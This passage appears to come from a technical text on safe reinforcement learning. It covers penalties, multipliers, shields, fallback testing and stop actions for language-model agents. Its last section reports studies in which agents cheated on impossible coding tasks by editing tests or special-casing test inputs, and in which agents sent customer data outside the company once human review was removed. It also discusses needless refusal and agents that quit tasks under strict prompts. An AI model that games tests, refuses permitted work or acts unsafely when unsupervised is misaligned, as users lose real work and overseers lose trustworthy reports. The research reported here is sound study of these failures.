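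The multiplier reacts late, though. Suppose a λ of 20 would be enough, but the agent takes ten rounds to change its behaviour. λ starts at zero and reaches 40 by then. If the agent stops failing altogether, λ falls by only 1 per round, so the agent remains too cautious for another 20 rounds. If the permitted failure rate is zero, λ can never fall. Starting λ at the calculated threshold instead of zero avoids many of the early failures.

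Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe this lag as a known weakness of multipliers. A fixed penalty has no lag, but they note that a poorly tuned one leads to constant violations or excessive caution. Their method keeps the multiplier and adds a correction that acts only while the agent exceeds the limit:

λ in use = λ + α × excess / (slope of the excess)².

The slope measures how much a small change in the policy's parameters affects the excess, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If the excess is 0.04 and α is 1, a slope of 1 adds 0.04 to λ, while a slope of 0.1 adds 4. The correction is therefore large when the policy has to change a lot to become safe, and small when a large correction would overshoot. In simulated navigation and walking tasks, the researchers report that the policy became safe again faster than with other multiplier or penalty methods and earned a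 higher return within the limits, though they devised some of the measures used in this comparison.

A multiplier can also meet its target on average without ever producing a policy that meets it. In the counterexample of Massiani and colleagues, the agent always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. If the multiplier oscillates around 10, the average failure rate during training may equal the permitted level. But the final policy could still be one that always fails, so the designer has to measure its failure rate.

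### Smooth and non-smooth penalties

An agent can exceed some limits, such as a speed limit, by a little or a lot. For these limits, the shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose a car can choose any speed x, the speed limit is 1, and the reward is 4x − x², which is highest at x = 2.

One option is a penalty of k times the square of the excess speed. The car then does best at a speed of (2 + k)/(1 + k), which is 1.1 for k = 9 and 1.01 for k = 99. No finite k brings it down to the limit of 1, because the reward rises by 2 points per unit of speed there while the squared penalty has a slope of zero. Going slightly over the limit therefore always adds more reward than penalty. A smooth penalty of this kind can keep the car within the limit only if the reward doesn't rise at the limit.

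The other option is a penalty of k times the excess itself. Its slope jumps from 0 to k at the limit. Any k above 2 outweighs the reward as soon as the speed exceeds the limit, so the best speed is exactly 1.

The same reasoning explains why no finite crash penalty removes all risk when the probability of a crash is x². The average penalty is then smooth, with zero slope at x = 0. But if every unsafe course ends in a crash, the agent incurs the full penalty as soon as it leaves the safe set, so a finite penalty is enough.

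The kink makes training less steady. With k = 10, the total rises by 2 points per unit of speed just below the limit and falls by 8 just above it, so the car's speed keeps jumping back and forth across the limit unless the training steps shrink. Combining a multiplier with a squared penalty avoids both problems. With a multiplier of 2, the slopes cancel at the limit, and the best speed is exactly 1 for any positive k. Belouadah and colleagues use this combination.

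### When failing early pays

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching its goal, which takes 30 steps. Its return for reaching the goal is −20. If it can crash in 2 steps, it loses only 2 points plus the penalty, so crashing gives a higher return unless the penalty is at least 18.

An untrained robot needs a much larger penalty than a trained one. If it wanders for 200 steps before it finds the goal, its return is −190, so crashing on step 2 is better unless the penalty exceeds 188. A penalty of 50 is enough to make crashing worse for a trained robot, but an untrained one may learn to crash before it learns the route. The designer can prevent this by also subtracting a point for each step left until the time limit when the robot crashes. With a limit of 200 steps, a robot that crashes on step 2 loses another 198 points on top of the penalty, so crashing is always worse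 than wandering.

Many simulated walking tasks contain the opposite incentive, an *alive bonus* for every step before the robot falls. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 1 point per step, a robot that falls loses up to 100 points in future bonuses. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from their tasks so that the reward would not already contain a hidden safety rule. A designer who leaves it in should count it as part of the penalty.

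### Violations that shrink later rewards

The method *constraints as terminations* makes the agent lose future rewards instead of points. Whenever the agent breaks a limit, the program calculates a termination probability δ and multiplies the reward for that step and all later ones by 1 − δ. For each limit, δ is

maximum probability × current excess / largest excess seen in training.

If the agent breaks several limits at once, only the largest δ counts, so a second, smaller violation costs nothing extra.

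*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. The maximum probability was 100% for hard limits, such as tipping over. For soft limits, such as a top speed of 0.25 metres per second, it rose gradually from 5% to 25% during training so that the robot wouldn't become too cautious at the start.

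Suppose the robot moves at 0.30 metres per second and the largest excess so far is 0.10. The current excess is half of that, so δ is 12.5%. If the robot expects 100 points from this step onwards, it loses 12.5 of them. If it earns 1 point per step with γ = 0.99 and exceeds the limit by this much at every step, its return falls from 100 to 6.5. A brief violation can still be worthwhile if it earns enough. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore describe soft limits as strong preferences and expect some violations to remain.

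The method goes wrong when rewards are negative, because it shrinks losses as well as gains. A robot that expects to lose 100 points can reduce the loss to 87.5 by speeding, or to zero by breaking a hard limit. Designers often subtract points for using power or moving jerkily, and fast, violent movements both use power and break limits. The method shrinks these deductions and the task reward by the same factor, so Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues are only partly right to argue that such a robot benefits twice, from whatever it gained by the violation and from the smaller deduction. The violation itself helps the robot only if its total reward from that step onwards is negative. That is most likely early in training, when the robot gets little task reward but already moves violently.

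One remedy is to make every reward zero or more. Instead of subtracting a penalty for power use, the program adds a reward of e^(−power/μ), where μ is a typical power level. The reward is 1 at zero power, 0.37 at μ and 0.05 at 3μ. The robot's return can then never be negative, so the robot never gains by shrinking it toward zero.

Even with this remedy, a slight breach of a hard limit earns the same zero as a severe one. The new reward is almost flat at very high power, so halving power from 10μ to 5μ earns a robot less than 0.01 extra points. A robot that stands still gets the full reward for saving power, so the task reward must be considerably larger.

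In simulation, the trained robot broke no hard limits and spent as little as a tenth as much time outside its soft limits as a robot trained without constraints. This comparison measures the effect of the constraints, so it doesn't show whether changing from deductions to rewards helped.

Dividing by the largest excess can cause a different failure. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) found it in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* when they trained a simulated spacecraft to catch tumbling debris. Suppose a collision during the approach once exceeded the force limit by 500 newtons. An excess of 10 newtons during the grasp then gives a δ of 0.25 × 10/500 = 0.5%, so the limit has almost no effect where precision matters most. The researchers split such a limit into a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies only near contact, each with its own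 largest excess. If the largest excess during the grasp is 20 newtons, the same 10 newtons give a δ of 12.5%.

### What to penalise

The designer can charge the agent for failing, for entering a state with no safe action, or for using the fallback.

A penalty for failure lets the agent find its own way to stay safe. But if a shield prevents every failure, the agent never incurs the penalty and so learns nothing from it.

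A penalty for entering a state with no safe action arrives earlier than a penalty for the failure itself, so it can be smaller. Massiani and colleagues point out that negative rewards outside the viability kernel never increase the failure penalty the designer needs. But a cautious check also penalises some states inside the kernel, which can increase the failure penalty needed.

The entry penalty also can't replace the failure penalty if the episode continues after entry. Once the car is at speed 4 with 5 free cells, it has already received the entry penalty. If crashing carries no further penalty, braking returns 4.8 points and the icy track returns 10.84, so the agent picks the track and hits the wall at full speed. The car needs a second penalty that depends on the impact speed.

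A penalty for using the fallback teaches an agent to brake before the shield has to. But if the agent decides when to call the fallback, it may become reluctant to do so. Suppose a crash costs 20 points and an emergency stop would reduce the chance of one from 10% to zero. The stop saves 2 points on average, so an agent that has to pay 3 for it will carry on driving. The fee must be smaller than

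reduction in crash probability × crash penalty.

If the designer wants the car to stop whenever stopping lowers the risk by at least one percentage point, the penalty for stopping has to be below 0.2, and lower still if stopping also delays the car. With a shield that acts automatically, the agent no longer chooses whether to stop, but it can still learn to exploit situations that the shield fails to recognise. The agent is also penalised for emergencies that others cause, and may learn to avoid busy roads.

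A better solution is to penalize the agent for being in a situation that requires the fallback, whether or not it then uses it. Using the fallback adds no further penalty, so the agent has no reason to hesitate, but it still has a reason to avoid such situations.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends that a reward measure outcomes, not the behaviour that the designer thinks will produce them. This is a more general reason for caution about a fallback penalty, which penalises behaviour. Of the 19 publications on self-driving cars that the paper reviewed, 13 clearly rewarded or penalised behaviour. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian or an unpredictable driver.

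### Auditing the penalty

A designer can check a penalty by calculating how many failures the agent would accept for a given gain. Knox and colleagues recommend finding *indifference points*, where a risky option and a safe one score equally under the reward function, and comparing the risk at those points with the risk people would accept.

If a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 1,000 for a crash, crashing once per kilometre scores the same as staying parked. Driving therefore scores higher than parking even if the car crashes every 1.1 kilometres. If the designer wants driving to be worthwhile only with at least 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty has to be 100 million points.

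The same calculation works for a single decision. An agent accepts a crash probability of up to

gain / (crash penalty + value of continuing safely).

With a penalty of 18.9 and a value of 8.05 for continuing, the toy car would accept a 3.7% chance of a crash to gain 1 point, which is one cell of progress. This does no harm on a dry road, because the car never has to take a risk and the penalty is large enough to rule out actions that are certain to cause a crash. On a wet road, where an action may only risk a crash, the same penalty is too small to keep the car from driving recklessly.

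Another check is to compare the total rewards of journeys that people would rank in the same order. Most people would rather leave a car parked than have it crash halfway. Suppose a journey covers 100 cells at 1 point each, without discounting, and the crash penalty is 20. A crash after 50 cells then returns 30 points, while staying parked returns zero. The crash scores higher, and the penalty would have to exceed 50 to reverse this order. Most of the published reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined failed their tests of preference order and risk tolerance.

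The audit has to include the discount factor γ and the length of a time step. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the penalty for a crash 5 seconds away is discounted to 61% of its full value. If an engineer halves the step to make the controller more responsive and leaves γ unchanged, that penalty falls to 37%.

Knox and colleagues also suggest measuring reward in money. If a trip is worth $20 and a crash costs $20,000, anyone can see that under this reward function a thousand trips make up for one crash, and can object. The same figures would be much harder to judge in points.

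An audited penalty may be too large to train with. At 100 million points, a single crash would dominate the network's updates. But if the designer keeps adjusting the penalty until the agent behaves well, it no longer reliably measures what matters. Knox and colleagues warn against this trial and error and recommend keeping the true reward separate from any additions that help the agent learn. The designer can therefore train with a moderate penalty and a shield, then score the finished agent with the audited reward, which stays fixed.

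## Measuring the effect on return and on safety

A designer can't judge whether a fallback is worth having from the reward alone, even if the reward has been audited. If the toy car continues at speed 4 with 9 free cells, it collects 8.32 points on the way to the crash. If a fallback brakes it to a standstill, it collects 5.61. The fallback lowers the return by 2.71 points, although it prevents a crash. Counting only crashes would favor too much caution, because a car that never moves never crashes.

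### Five measures and a worked example

The designer needs several measures because a good value on any one of them can hide a problem.

| Measure | What a good value can hide |
|---|---|
| Return with the fallback active | An agent that constantly proposes unsafe actions and depends on correction |
| Return and failures with the fallback removed, in a simulator | A fallback that interrupts the agent without reason |
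| Interventions per 1,000 steps | Very long interventions, or a check that misses real dangers |
| Reward lost per intervention | A very large number of interventions |
| Failures during training | An agent that has learned to do nothing |

RECREG's model-based Pac-Man agent, for example, would look excellent on safety alone, although it almost never reached the food.

The total reward lost to a fallback is the number of interventions multiplied by the average reward lost in each. Suppose a trip has 1,000 steps worth 1 point each, and the fallback stops the car twice. If each stop loses 30 steps, the car loses 60 points, or 6% of its return. A different fallback might intervene ten times but only slow the car down, losing 3 steps each time, for a total of 3%. An engineer who compared only the number of interventions would pick the first design, which loses more reward.

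The log records only what happened with the fallback, so it doesn't show how much reward each intervention lost. In a simulator, the engineer can restart from the state just before each intervention and run it twice, once with the fallback and once with the agent's own action. The engineer should record the cases where the agent's own action leads to a crash separately. The other interventions are false alarms, and the average difference in reward between their paired runs measures how much reward an unnecessary intervention loses.

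Some drawbacks don't appear in the return. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) also measure *chattering*, in which a controller keeps trying to break a limit and a safety filter keeps stopping it. They divide each step-to-step change in the control input by the step length, square the results, add them up and take the square root. For the car that starts at speed 3 with 7 free cells and always tries to speed up, the control inputs were changes in speed of −1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1 and −1, which give a score of 4. The stricter rule for handing back control lowers the score to 2.8.

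### When a fallback raises the return

A fallback can raise the average return by preventing failures that end an episode. Suppose stopping the car at step 400 of the 1,000-step trip loses 30 points, while a crash there would lose the remaining 600. Such stops raise the average return if more than 30/600, or 5%, of them prevent a crash. If fewer do, the designer has to justify the fallback by the harm it prevents but the reward leaves out.

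A shield can also help by narrowing the search. With three actions per step, there are 59,049 possible ten-step plans. If the shield removes one action at each step, 1,024 remain.

Both effects probably contributed to the results in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. On the slippery floor beside lava, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In a second game, where an adversary chased the agent, the agent with a shield that allowed no risk could concentrate on the task. The unshielded agent never learned to escape, and its reward stayed low. The program calculated the shields from a complete model of each game before training began, so part of the gain comes from knowledge that the unshielded agent had to acquire by failing.

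The lane-changing agents, by contrast, reached their goal less often with their safety layer than without it. The results differ partly because the unprotected lane-changing agents collided in only about 1% of motorway scenarios. Preventing every collision there could add about one percentage point to the success rate, but the layer's caution lowered the rate by far more than that.

### Counting failures during training

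An agent's final return doesn't show how many times it failed during training, so Thomas and colleagues plotted return against the total number of violations so far. On such a plot, an agent that reaches a given speed after 10 falls is clearly better than one that needs 1,000, even if the two finished policies are identical.

The experiments used four simulated robots learning to move forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. A violation was a fall or, for the runner, touching the ground with its head. Each method had five runs. The program that learns a model of the robot's movements and applies the calculated penalty earned at least as much reward as four model-free safety methods, including a version of Recovery RL, and had a fraction of their violations.

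That comparison changes two things, the penalty and the use of a learned model. A model lets an agent learn from fewer real steps, which also gives it fewer opportunities to fall. Comparing the same program with and without the penalty is a better test of the penalty. Without the penalty, the program learned about as quickly but had more violations. Thomas and colleagues also used only the model-free version of Recovery RL, although the version that plans ahead had done much better in the block tasks of the original study. They tuned the risk settings for Recovery RL and reused them for the other three safety methods, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

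A method's failure count should include every failure the method requires, wherever it happens. For SafeExplorer's four-legged robot, counting the falls from training the recovery controller removed most of the advantage over PPO.

### Which kind of intervention costs least

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor in position despite random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, Q-learning with a neural network (DQN), and two other off-policy algorithms, TD3 and SAC. They trained each combination ten times. Every protected agent stayed safe. The methods differed more clearly on the quadrotor task, where replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average return.

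Results differ greatly between algorithms, which the average does not show. The table gives the mean reward in 30 test flights for three algorithms trained on the proposed action without a penalty for interventions. Values closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Random replacement | Failsafe controller | Projection | Mask | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.86 |
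| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.90 |

A different protected agent earned the highest reward in each row. Protection greatly raised the reward in the first and last rows, where the unprotected agents had violation rates of 0.94 and 0.95. In the middle row, the unprotected agent had no violations in its test flights and earned slightly more than any of the protected ones. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much. In the first row, the failsafe controller and projection differ by 0.04, but the standard deviation of each is about 0.1.

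Krasowski and colleagues also cite an energy management study by Ceusters and colleagues in which a failsafe controller did better than random replacement. The quality of the controller is a likely reason. A controller that already runs an energy system tolerably well is a better substitute than a random action, but one that only keeps a quadrotor within its limits may not be. Random replacement is therefore a good first candidate to test against the available failsafe controller.

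Projection may have done poorly because it leaves the system at the edge of the safe set, where few actions are safe at the next step. If the toy car is at speed 3 with 7 free cells and tries to speed up, projection makes it hold its speed, which leaves 4 free cells and makes braking the only safe action. If a failsafe controller brakes instead, the car is at speed 2 with 5 free cells and can safely brake or hold. A few unsafe proposals in a row can therefore leave an agent that uses projection with almost no safe actions.

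The benchmark also used different definitions of intervention rate for different methods. For replacement and projection, it was the share of steps on which the safety function changed the action. For masking, it was the size of the safe action set during the episode relative to its size when the quadrotor is at rest in its target position. A masking rate of 0.28 therefore does not mean that the mask intervened in 28% of steps, and the rates for masking and replacement are not comparable.

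### A penalty on interventions

The constant penalty for interventions improved the benchmark's average results, but its effect varied between agents. For continuous PPO with random replacement, interventions fell from 23% to 10% of steps, and the reward improved from −0.39 to −0.28. For discrete PPO with projection, interventions fell from 46% to 2%, and the reward improved from −0.34 to −0.24. For continuous PPO with a failsafe controller, interventions fell from 27% to 8%, but the reward also fell, from −0.27 to −0.31. For TD3 with random replacement, the penalty improved neither the intervention rate nor the reward.

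Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found such a penalty much harder to use. Their simulated robot had to drive to the correct button among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent put avoiding the shield ahead of its task, which it did badly.

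Differences between the tasks probably explain the disagreement. A quadrotor that holds its position in the middle of the safe region earns its reward and avoids interventions at the same time, but a robot that has to cross a crowded area can avoid interventions most reliably by not crossing. Designers should therefore expect a penalty to work well when the task leads the agent away from danger, and check the return closely when it doesn't.

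Thumm and colleagues proposed a way to prevent shield interventions without penalizing the agent. Their shield checks short pieces of a movement, so it may approve the beginning of an action and then have to stop the robot halfway. Before the action begins, a second check covers the whole action and a stop after it. If the action fails this check, the program looks for a better one. *Proactive replacement* tries random actions until one passes. *Proactive projection* moves the robot's target back along its intended path to a point it can reach without a collision. The shield stays on in case the replacement or projection fails.

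The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target near a moving person, with five training runs of a million steps. With the shield alone, the failsafe controller acted on 25 of every 1,000 steps. Proactive replacement and projection each reduced this to about 2.5. Proactive replacement did not reduce reward, and projection reduced it only slightly. In the driving tasks, proactive replacement was less effective because it often found no random action that passed the safety check. Projection still prevented most interventions there, but slightly reduced return.

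The researchers wanted fewer interventions because sudden braking is uncomfortable for people and hard on machinery, and because a robot may need a long time to recover from a full stop. They measured interventions and reward but not the time lost per stop, so an engineer has to test the robot to find out whether a tenfold reduction in interventions saves 1% or 10% of its working time.

### Choosing the replacement by its consequences

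A fixed fallback does not account for what happens afterwards. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* instead selects a replacement action by its predicted return. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also builds a model of its environment and trains on simulated moves.

At each step, the shield checks whether the agent's policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If not, the program copies the values of nearby states into a temporary table. It simulates moves from those states, with the shield correcting every unsafe move, and updates the temporary table. It then normally takes the action with the highest new value. The original table remains unchanged because an obstacle blocking the way now may soon be gone.

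The researchers trained an agent on two small grids and then changed them. In the first, new obstacles blocked the usual route. In the second, a gate was closed until the third step. The table gives the number of steps the agent took, divided by the fewest steps possible.

| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Shield that replaces unsafe moves with a stop | Never arrived | 1.00 |
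| Predictive shield, N = 0 | Never arrived | 1.07 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Agent retrained on the changed grid | 1.00 | 1.35 |

Stopping was the best possible response at the gate but useless in front of a permanent obstacle. If the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later, a detour would have been quicker than waiting. On the first grid, increasing the lookahead from N = 1 to N = 2 shortened the path by about 1.5% but increased the computing time per step by 53%.

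These grids have at most 49 cells, and the obstacles don't move. If an obstacle could move one cell per step in any direction, a cautious prediction would have to block up to 25 cells after two moves, so the shield might find no safe route.

Under the experiment's training reward, an agent that crashes early gets a higher return than one that waits until the episode runs out of time. The agent lost 1 point per step and 50 for a collision, so waiting in front of an obstacle for the full 1,000 steps would return −1,000, while a collision that ended the episode on the third step would return −53. A report on a fallback should therefore list successes, collisions and episodes that ran out of time separately.

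### Agents that rely on being corrected

An agent that trains with a filter may never learn to stay safe without it, as happened with the lane-changing agents. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge this risk but don't consider it a problem if the filter stays on in the finished system. They evaluated their controllers with the filter on.

By that standard, training with the filter clearly helped. The controllers were trained in simulation and flown on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. A controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on, because the filter kept making corrections that the controller had never experienced. One trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and accurately. The filter prevented violations during training, and training with it took fewer steps and made the drone chatter less afterwards.

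*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) requires the same filter in training and in operation, so the agent learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) likewise treats the return of the agent and shield together as the objective.

They are right about the objective, but testing the agent without the fallback is still useful because it measures how much safety depends on the fallback. Suppose a fault disables the fallback on one trip in 10,000. If the agent crashes on a quarter of its trips without the fallback, these faults lead to a crash about once in 40,000 trips, compared with once in a million if it crashes on 1% of them. The designer can reduce this risk by making the fallback more reliable or by making the agent less dependent on it, for example with a penalty for corrections.

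*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering during training need not limit how good an agent can become, as many researchers have assumed it does. The filter keeps the agent in the safe set while the learning algorithm optimizes only the task reward, and the agent still approaches the best return that any policy can earn under the safety rule.

The theorem is consistent with the lower success rate on the motorway. It describes the limit of unlimited training, whereas real training stops earlier. It also compares the agent with the best policy that obeys the rule, while the motorway study compared its agent with others that were free to break the rule. If an over-cautious filter always blocks a good action, the agent can't recover that action however long it trains.

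### Acceptance tests for the fallback

Ordinary evaluation may never test the fallback in states where no safe action is left, which is where it matters most. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues choose starting states at random and discard those from which the filter can't find a safe plan. The method in *Data-Driven Synthesis* ends or resets a run whenever the system is outside the shield's set. Both rules make sense in training, but an evaluation that keeps them will never start with an empty safe action set. The engineer has to create such states on purpose, in a simulator or at a test site without people.

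**Start with an empty set.** For the toy car, the engineer can test all ten irrecoverable states and compare the impact speed with the lowest one possible:

| Starting state | Lowest possible impact speed |
|---|---|
| Speed 2 with no free cells, speed 3 with 2, speed 4 with 5 | 1 |
| Speed 3 with 0 or 1 free cells, speed 4 with 3 or 4 | 2 |
| Speed 4 with 0, 1 or 2 free cells | 3 |

Full braking gives the lowest impact speed in every case, so any fallback that hits at a higher speed fails the test. For a larger system, the engineer can compare the fallback with the best manoeuvre that a slow planner finds offline. The test should also include false alarms, in which the check rejects every action although the system could still recover. In those cases, the fallback has to avoid the failure.

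To test the fallback, the engineer forces the check to fail in the middle of an ordinary trip by making it reject every action, exceed its time limit or crash. The fallback must take over on the same step, and the log must record the cause. Speed 4 with exactly 6 free cells is a good test case because the car can stop only if it brakes at once. The engineer should repeat the test at every step of a trip, including while the fallback is already running and just after a restart.

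**Delay the actuators.** Real brakes take time to respond. If the car keeps its speed v for k steps before the brakes act, it needs kv more free cells:

| Speed | No delay | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

A car that can stop from speed 4 within 6 free cells hits the obstacle at speed 3 if its brakes respond one step late. The engineer should increase the delay until the fallback fails, then compare that limit with the longest delay measured on the real machine. If the margin is too small, the check has to account for the delay, which makes it reject some actions earlier.

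### What a test without failures proves

The toy car always behaves in the same way, so testing each state once is enough. Where chance plays a part, a test without failures only limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If the fallback fails with probability p, the probability that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this equals 0.05:

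p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If one of those trials fails, the limit rises to about 0.16%. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the engineer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure.

By the same formula, 30 flights without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% per flight. The unprotected discrete PPO agent in the benchmark had no violations in its test flights, but that does not rule out occasional failures. Krasowski and colleagues report that the unprotected agents still committed some violations during training, even after their performance had levelled off.

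The trials must be independent and resemble the emergencies that the system will face. Steps within one journey don't count as separate trials, and neither do simulator restarts with the same random numbers. The engineer also can't test the fallback on the states used to tune it. *Data-Driven Synthesis* likewise uses one set of data to enlarge a shield and another to certify it. If the engineer changes the fallback after a failure, the count of trials restarts from zero.

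The effect of a given failure rate per use depends on how often the fallback is used. If the car uses its fallback twice in 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.1% per use means one failure every 500,000 steps, or about 14 hours of driving at ten steps per second. A fallback that never failed in 3,000 trials could still have this rate, and would then fail about twice a week in a car that drives four hours a day.

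## Giving language-model agents a way to stop

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model carries out a user's task by calling software tools, for example to send emails, edit files or move money. It can run out of safe ways to do its task, just as the car can. Suppose a user asks it to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, and the note contains two addresses. Nobody can reverse a Bitcoin transfer, so sending the Bitcoin to either address risks losing all of it.

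Unlike the car, the agent usually still has a harmless action, because it can leave the money where it is, but it has no safe action that completes the task. It can quit and explain why, ask the user, wait for more information, or escalate the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

Stopping partway through a task can also do damage, as it can when a car is changing lanes. An agent that quits halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable.

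### Telling an agent that it may quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, added a quit action that ends the task immediately with an explanation. They changed only the prompt and did not train any model. In one version of the prompt, they told the agent that it could quit at any time. In a stricter version, they told it that it must quit if it could not rule out harm from any possible next action, or if it lacked the information to act safely. They also told it not to quit if another action was definitely safe, or if it could first gather information safely.

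The researchers tested 12 models in 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. The requests are harmless but leave out information the agent needs. The language model Qwen3-32B scored each session from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The table compares the ordinary prompt with the strict one.

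| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks the agent quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |
| Average change, 12 models | +0.40 | −0.03 | |

Merely allowing the agent to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the small gain to the agent's strong tendency to finish the task.

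The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because some models hardly ever quit. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open-weight models gained 0.15 in safety and 0.04 in helpfulness. Every scenario contained a hidden risk, so the study doesn't show how often the strict prompt would make an agent abandon an ordinary task.

### An exit from impossible tasks

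An agent with no way to stop may cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function returns 2 while a test requires 3. The agents were told to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed the tests had cheated. Some edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the value it required, or created an object that counted as equal to anything.

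In the main experiment, the prompt told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. But the surrounding program gave them no way to stop, and after each failed attempt it showed them the errors and had them try again. The researchers then let agents end the task by submitting a fixed phrase that called for human intervention. On one set of realistic software tasks, this cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Success on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly.

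These results come from changing the prompt and the program around the model, without any training. A strict prompt alone reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short, single-file problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the realistic tasks. A designer who tells an agent to stop should therefore also check that the program lets the agent stop. The models date from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

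### Testing for needless refusal

An agent that quits every task avoids harm but gets nothing done, so Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, test whether agents stop only when they need to. They cut off 157 recorded agent sessions just before a risky decision and varied the circumstances to produce 1,249 test items. Each of 20 models then wrote the agent's next thought and action. This study also involved no training.

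Many of the items form pairs with the same underlying goal. In a *safe-path* item, at least one action does what the user asked and avoids the harm in question, while in a *no-safe-path* item no action does both. For example, a home agent asked to switch off everything unnecessary for the night can comply and leave the refrigerator on. If the user insists on switching off every device, the agent can't leave the refrigerator on without disobeying.

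| Models | Unsafe actions, safe path | Unsafe actions, no safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, such as GPT-5.4 | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

All 20 models acted unsafely more often when they had no safe path. In that situation, the frontier models most often proposed an alternative, doing so in 27% to 31% of cases. When they acted unsafely, they mostly carried out the request or gathered more information, so gathering information is not always a safe fallback.

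An agent that refuses everything would have an unsafe rate of zero, because the judges rated every refusal as safe. Detecting needless refusal therefore requires measuring how often an agent refuses when it has a safe path. Models specially tuned for safety refused in such cases more often than the other open-weight models.

The agents also depended heavily on supervision to act safely. Shang and colleagues took 86 cases in which an agent had acted safely and removed any chance to review the action before it took effect. The agent then acted unsafely in 45. In one scenario, models at first did not send customer data outside the company, but sent the same data once the user had approved the transfer in advance and become unavailable. An agent whose fallback is to ask therefore needs a second fallback for when nobody answers.

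A panel of language models assigned the labels. In a validation study, a similar panel's labels matched human judgements of safety in 79% of cases, so gaps of a few points between models mean little. The test also covers only the next decision, so it doesn't show whether an agent that stops once would later resume the harmful task.

### SafeCommit: act, check or stop

Deciding when to stop is hardest when the agent's information may be out of date. Suppose an agent has to delete temporary files and then email a completion note. Its memory contains a folder and a recipient, but colleagues may now use the folder for shared results, and an attacker may have planted the address. Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, propose a procedure for such cases:

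1. The program lists the possible situations that affect whether an action is safe, and discards those that the evidence makes implausible.
2. If an action is safe in every remaining situation, the program certifies it and carries it out.
3. If no action qualifies, the program runs a check with few side effects, chosen to rule out as much as possible of what blocks an action for its cost. It then starts again.
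4. If no check is worthwhile or the budget runs out, the program defers when new evidence may arrive, escalates when it lacks authority, and abstains when no acceptable action seems achievable.

In the example, the agent can't go ahead with the deletion because the results may be shared, or with the email because the address may have been planted. Looking up the folder's owner can resolve the doubt about the deletion, and looking up the recipient in a directory can resolve the doubt about the email. Asking the user "are you sure?" may not resolve either one.

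The program decides which situations are implausible by scoring how badly each one fits the evidence, including the age and source of each record. The designer scores past cases whose true situation is known in the same way, and uses those scores to set a cut-off that keeps the true situation with a probability of at least 1 − α. A certified action is safe in every remaining situation, so it can be unsafe only if the program has discarded the true one. The probability of an unsafe certified action is therefore at most α.

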